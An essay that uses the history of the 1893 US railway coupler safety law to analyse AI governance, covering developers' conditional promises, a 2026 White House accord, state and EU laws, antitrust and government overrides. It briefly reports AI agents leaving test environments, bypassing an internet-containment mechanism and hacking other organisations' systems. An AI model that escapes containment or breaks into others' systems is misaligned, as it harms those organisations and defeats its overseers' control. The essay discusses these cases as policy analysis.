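Several states passed conflicting coupler laws in the 1880s. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, a history published by the US railway regulator, writes that these conflicts led parts of the industry to favour a federal law. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) gives the same reason for the American Railway Association's support. But the industry was divided, and Usselman cites railway opposition in congressional hearings and the trade press. Much of the pressure for legislation came from Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and preacher who campaigned for years after seeing a brakeman's hand crushed.

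President Benjamin Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act on 2 March 1893. From 1 January 1898, railways could not use a car in interstate traffic unless it coupled automatically on impact and workers could uncouple it without going between the cars. The text, U.S. Congress' *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, required this result but did not prescribe Janney's design or any other. Each violation carried a $100 penalty. Railways could no longer argue in court that a worker hurt by an illegal car had accepted the risk by staying in the job.

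Congress also let a railway that had fitted enough of its own cars with air brakes refuse other railways' cars without them, which put pressure on those railways to fit them. The American Railway Association had 90 days to choose a standard height for couplers. If it didn't, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal regulator, would choose one.

The railways missed the deadline. In mid-1898 only 68 per cent of cars had safety couplers, so if trains mixed cars at random, fewer than half of all pairs coupled automatically. The act gave the ICC the power to extend the deadline, and an index of government publications lists two extensions by the ICC, although Invention & Technology credits Congress. In December 1897 the ICC gave the railways two more years but made them report on their equipment every six months (Monthly Catalog, *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2*). It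 later added seven months, which took the deadline to August 1900 (Monthly Catalog, *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time*). Many railways had blamed the depression of the mid-1890s for their delay. By mid-1901 about 98 per cent of freight cars had automatic couplers.

### Deaths and injuries before and after

McDonald gives yearly casualties among trainmen from coupling and uncoupling cars. The rates below follow from his figures.

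| Year | Trainmen | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 2,457 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

Aldrich's death rates for 1895 and 1901 match McDonald's. Aldrich's rate for 1889 is 1.73, the same as the rate for 1893, so coupling was as deadly in 1893 as four years earlier, despite the voluntary standard.

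The law can't explain the whole fall in deaths. They dropped from 310 to 181 in the first year, before the railways could have replaced many couplers. A depression had begun, and the railways employed about a tenth fewer trainmen and probably moved fewer cars. They had also begun fitting the new equipment before the act, partly because, as Aldrich notes, it made them more productive. But the death rate was lower still in 1902, when the railways employed far more trainmen than in 1893. The British rate fell by only about a fifth between 1889 and 1901, while the American rate fell by more than half. The new couplers probably saved many lives, and the law contributed mainly by getting the couplers onto nearly every car.

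Deaths from coupling railway cars rose again after 1902. The law had made railways buy the equipment but had not made them maintain it, and in 1904 the Interstate Commerce Commission reported that a fifth of the country's cars had defective couplers.

### Promises that depend on rivals

An AI developer can promise to accept a limit if its rivals do, to try to get some of the benefit of a shared rule without waiting for a law. Anthropic made three such promises in an appendix to version 3.0 of its policy. The first two concern "highly capable" models, such as a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into a single year.

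- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
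- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay applies if one close competitor is careless, which Anthropic considers likely. If two rivals both make the second promise, it requires them to keep up strong safeguards they both already have, but not to adopt them if neither has them. The railways were stuck in much the same way in 1888, and a legal deadline helped because no railway had to go first.

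The first promise could matter soon, because in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold defined the same way, based on the models it expected to build. But Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor was about to catch up. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions apply, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

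### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The accord asks developers for four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training and after release, and stop it from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
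2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies already had several of these practices, but they had not always worked. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

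The outer layers could matter more. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' computers. Such warnings would be harder to ignore if a board committee heard them directly and its members were willing to overrule the executives.

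Trump called the accord "morally binding". Like the coupler standard of 1887, it creates no new legal requirements, but that standard was specific. None of the accord's four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, so a company could pass every audit and still release a model that its rivals considered reckless. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

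### Laws in California, New York and the EU

Three laws go further than the accord, because someone outside the company can enforce them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks and protect the models |
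| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety framework. A developer can still change the framework, but must publish its reasons within 30 days. This should make it harder for a company to let a promise lapse quietly, as OpenAI did with its computing pledge. But the company still writes its own framework and can make it weak. Anthropic handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the law does not automatically make everything in its Responsible Scaling Policy a legal duty.

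New York's legislators first passed a stronger bill, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a version closer to California's, without the ban and with much smaller fines. In November 2026, Anthropic was taking in $1 million about every six and a half minutes, so bad publicity would probably worry it more than either state's fines.

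The EU can fine AI providers 3% of their yearly revenue, which for Anthropic is about $2.4 billion. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, as The Next Web explained that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission might open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that month, after both disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption protects the companies, because the incidents happened during testing. If they are right, the strictest law in force would not cover some of the most serious incidents so far.

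### The law Amodei wants

Amodei has asked for a stricter American law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control or automate AI research. The proposal also included fines that would be tied to a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

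In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow down so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His November essay sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Only the last two directly reduce what a company can gain by rushing, but nobody could enforce them without the information from the other three.

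Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also argues that companies should be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points, and thinks liability is essential but not enough on its own.

Sacks objects that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicts long queues for approval and a handicap against China. The worry about queues is reasonable, because a regulator with too few skilled testers could delay a harmless model for months. But as long as every company has to wait, the delay does not favour the less careful ones.

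Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has nearly the opposite worry. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. A rule that delays every company equally helps the leader stay ahead. That is a good reason for someone else to write the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is a bad idea. In 1893, railways that had already fitted air brakes also gained from a law that made the others catch up.

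### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claimed the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

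The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements are weak evidence of one. A real agreement to delay would be much riskier for the companies, even if they made it for good reasons. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected that defence. Judges tend to be more lenient about shared technical standards, so agreeing on how to test a model should be legally safer than agreeing on when to release it.

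Companies can avoid most of this problem by asking for a law. They may legally lobby for one together, and obeying it isn't a conspiracy. The 1893 act even directed the railways' own association to choose the height of the couplers. Congress or a regulator could give AI developers a similarly narrow task. *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

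### Checking compliance, and developers outside the rules

A railway inspector could test a coupler by pushing two cars together. An AI regulator could probably detect a very large training run from its chip and electricity use, but would find it much harder to tell whether researchers were using a finished model to design the next one. This is why Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's policy offers a more limited check. Outside reviewers of its risk reports cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and they comment on what the public version leaves out. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and the policy requires a full review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits a lot of important information.

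Congress had an advantage over AI regulators, because a railway that wanted to exchange freight across state lines had to use the national network. Some companies still argued that its railway safety act didn't cover their cars, and Congress had to widen it in 1903. The EU has some of the same power over AI companies that want European customers, but less over a developer that keeps its best model for internal research, or one in China that lets people download its models for free.

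Sacks assumes that China will not accept the same limits as the United States. China does regulate its own developers. Since 2023, many have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, but the assessments largely cover political content. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. He supports three bills on chip exports and has welcomed a hotline that lets the two governments report AI incidents to each other.

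The risk from China depends on how long a rule delays American companies. If American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead, as Amodei believes, they could wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for research and probably stay ahead. A delay of a year or two would require either China's agreement or chip controls that slowed China by about as much.

### When governments override developers

On 10 June 2026, Axios reported Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A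 June executive order had asked developers for voluntary early access to their models and said it did not create a licensing system, but Lawfare's analysis concludes that one now exists in practice.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days. Anthropic's lost sales are hard to estimate because some customers could have switched to its older models. Judging by the company's revenue and share sale in November, the withdrawal did no obvious lasting damage. But the case shows that even a developer's control over its own models depends on the government. It also differs from the law with required tests that Amodei had asked for. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. Developers therefore had little guidance on how to avoid another withdrawal.

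The government stopped a company from selling its models in the June case, and it punished Anthropic for a safety choice in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar principles.

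The courts have disagreed about the designation, which the government made under two laws. In August a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. On 13 October the company asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer discussed it in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

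Anthropic went to court instead of dropping its limits, and it suffered real losses as a result. This is some of the best evidence that a developer can keep to a safety choice under heavy pressure. It is weaker evidence that the choice changed what the military does, because the Pentagon could buy from other companies. The appeals court's reasoning could also affect other developers. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, but a developer needs that ability to correct a model or add a safeguard.

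### Standards that settle too early

Rules can also lock in a weak standard. Anthropic makes a version of this objection in its policy, calling specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and asking developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. Anthropic has an interest in flexible rules, but the problem is real. A law written in 2023 might have required filters on a chatbot's answers but not covered agents that break into other companies' computers.

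Railways show the drawbacks of both adopting a standard early and waiting for a better one. American freight trains still use couplers descended from Janney's, and workers still go between the cars to connect the air hoses for the brakes. A later standard might have joined the hoses automatically. But Europe did not settle on an automatic coupler for ordinary freight cars, and workers there still join most of them by hand more than a century later. European railways are now trying to agree on a coupler that would also connect the air and data lines. If they succeed, their coupler will be better than the American one, but several generations of workers will have coupled cars by hand in the meantime.

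Congress reduced the danger in 1893 by requiring a result instead of a particular design. In 1904 the Supreme Court decided the case of a brakeman named Johnson, who had lost a hand while coupling a locomotive to a dining car. Both had automatic couplers, but of types that didn't couple with each other, and the Court ruled that this did not satisfy the law.

In 1903 Congress required power brakes on half the cars in a train and let the regulator, the ICC, raise that share. McDonald reports that the ICC raised it to 75 per cent in 1905 and 85 per cent in 1910. An AI law could similarly start with modest tests and let a regulator tighten them, so the rules could take effect before anyone knew exactly what the final standard should be.
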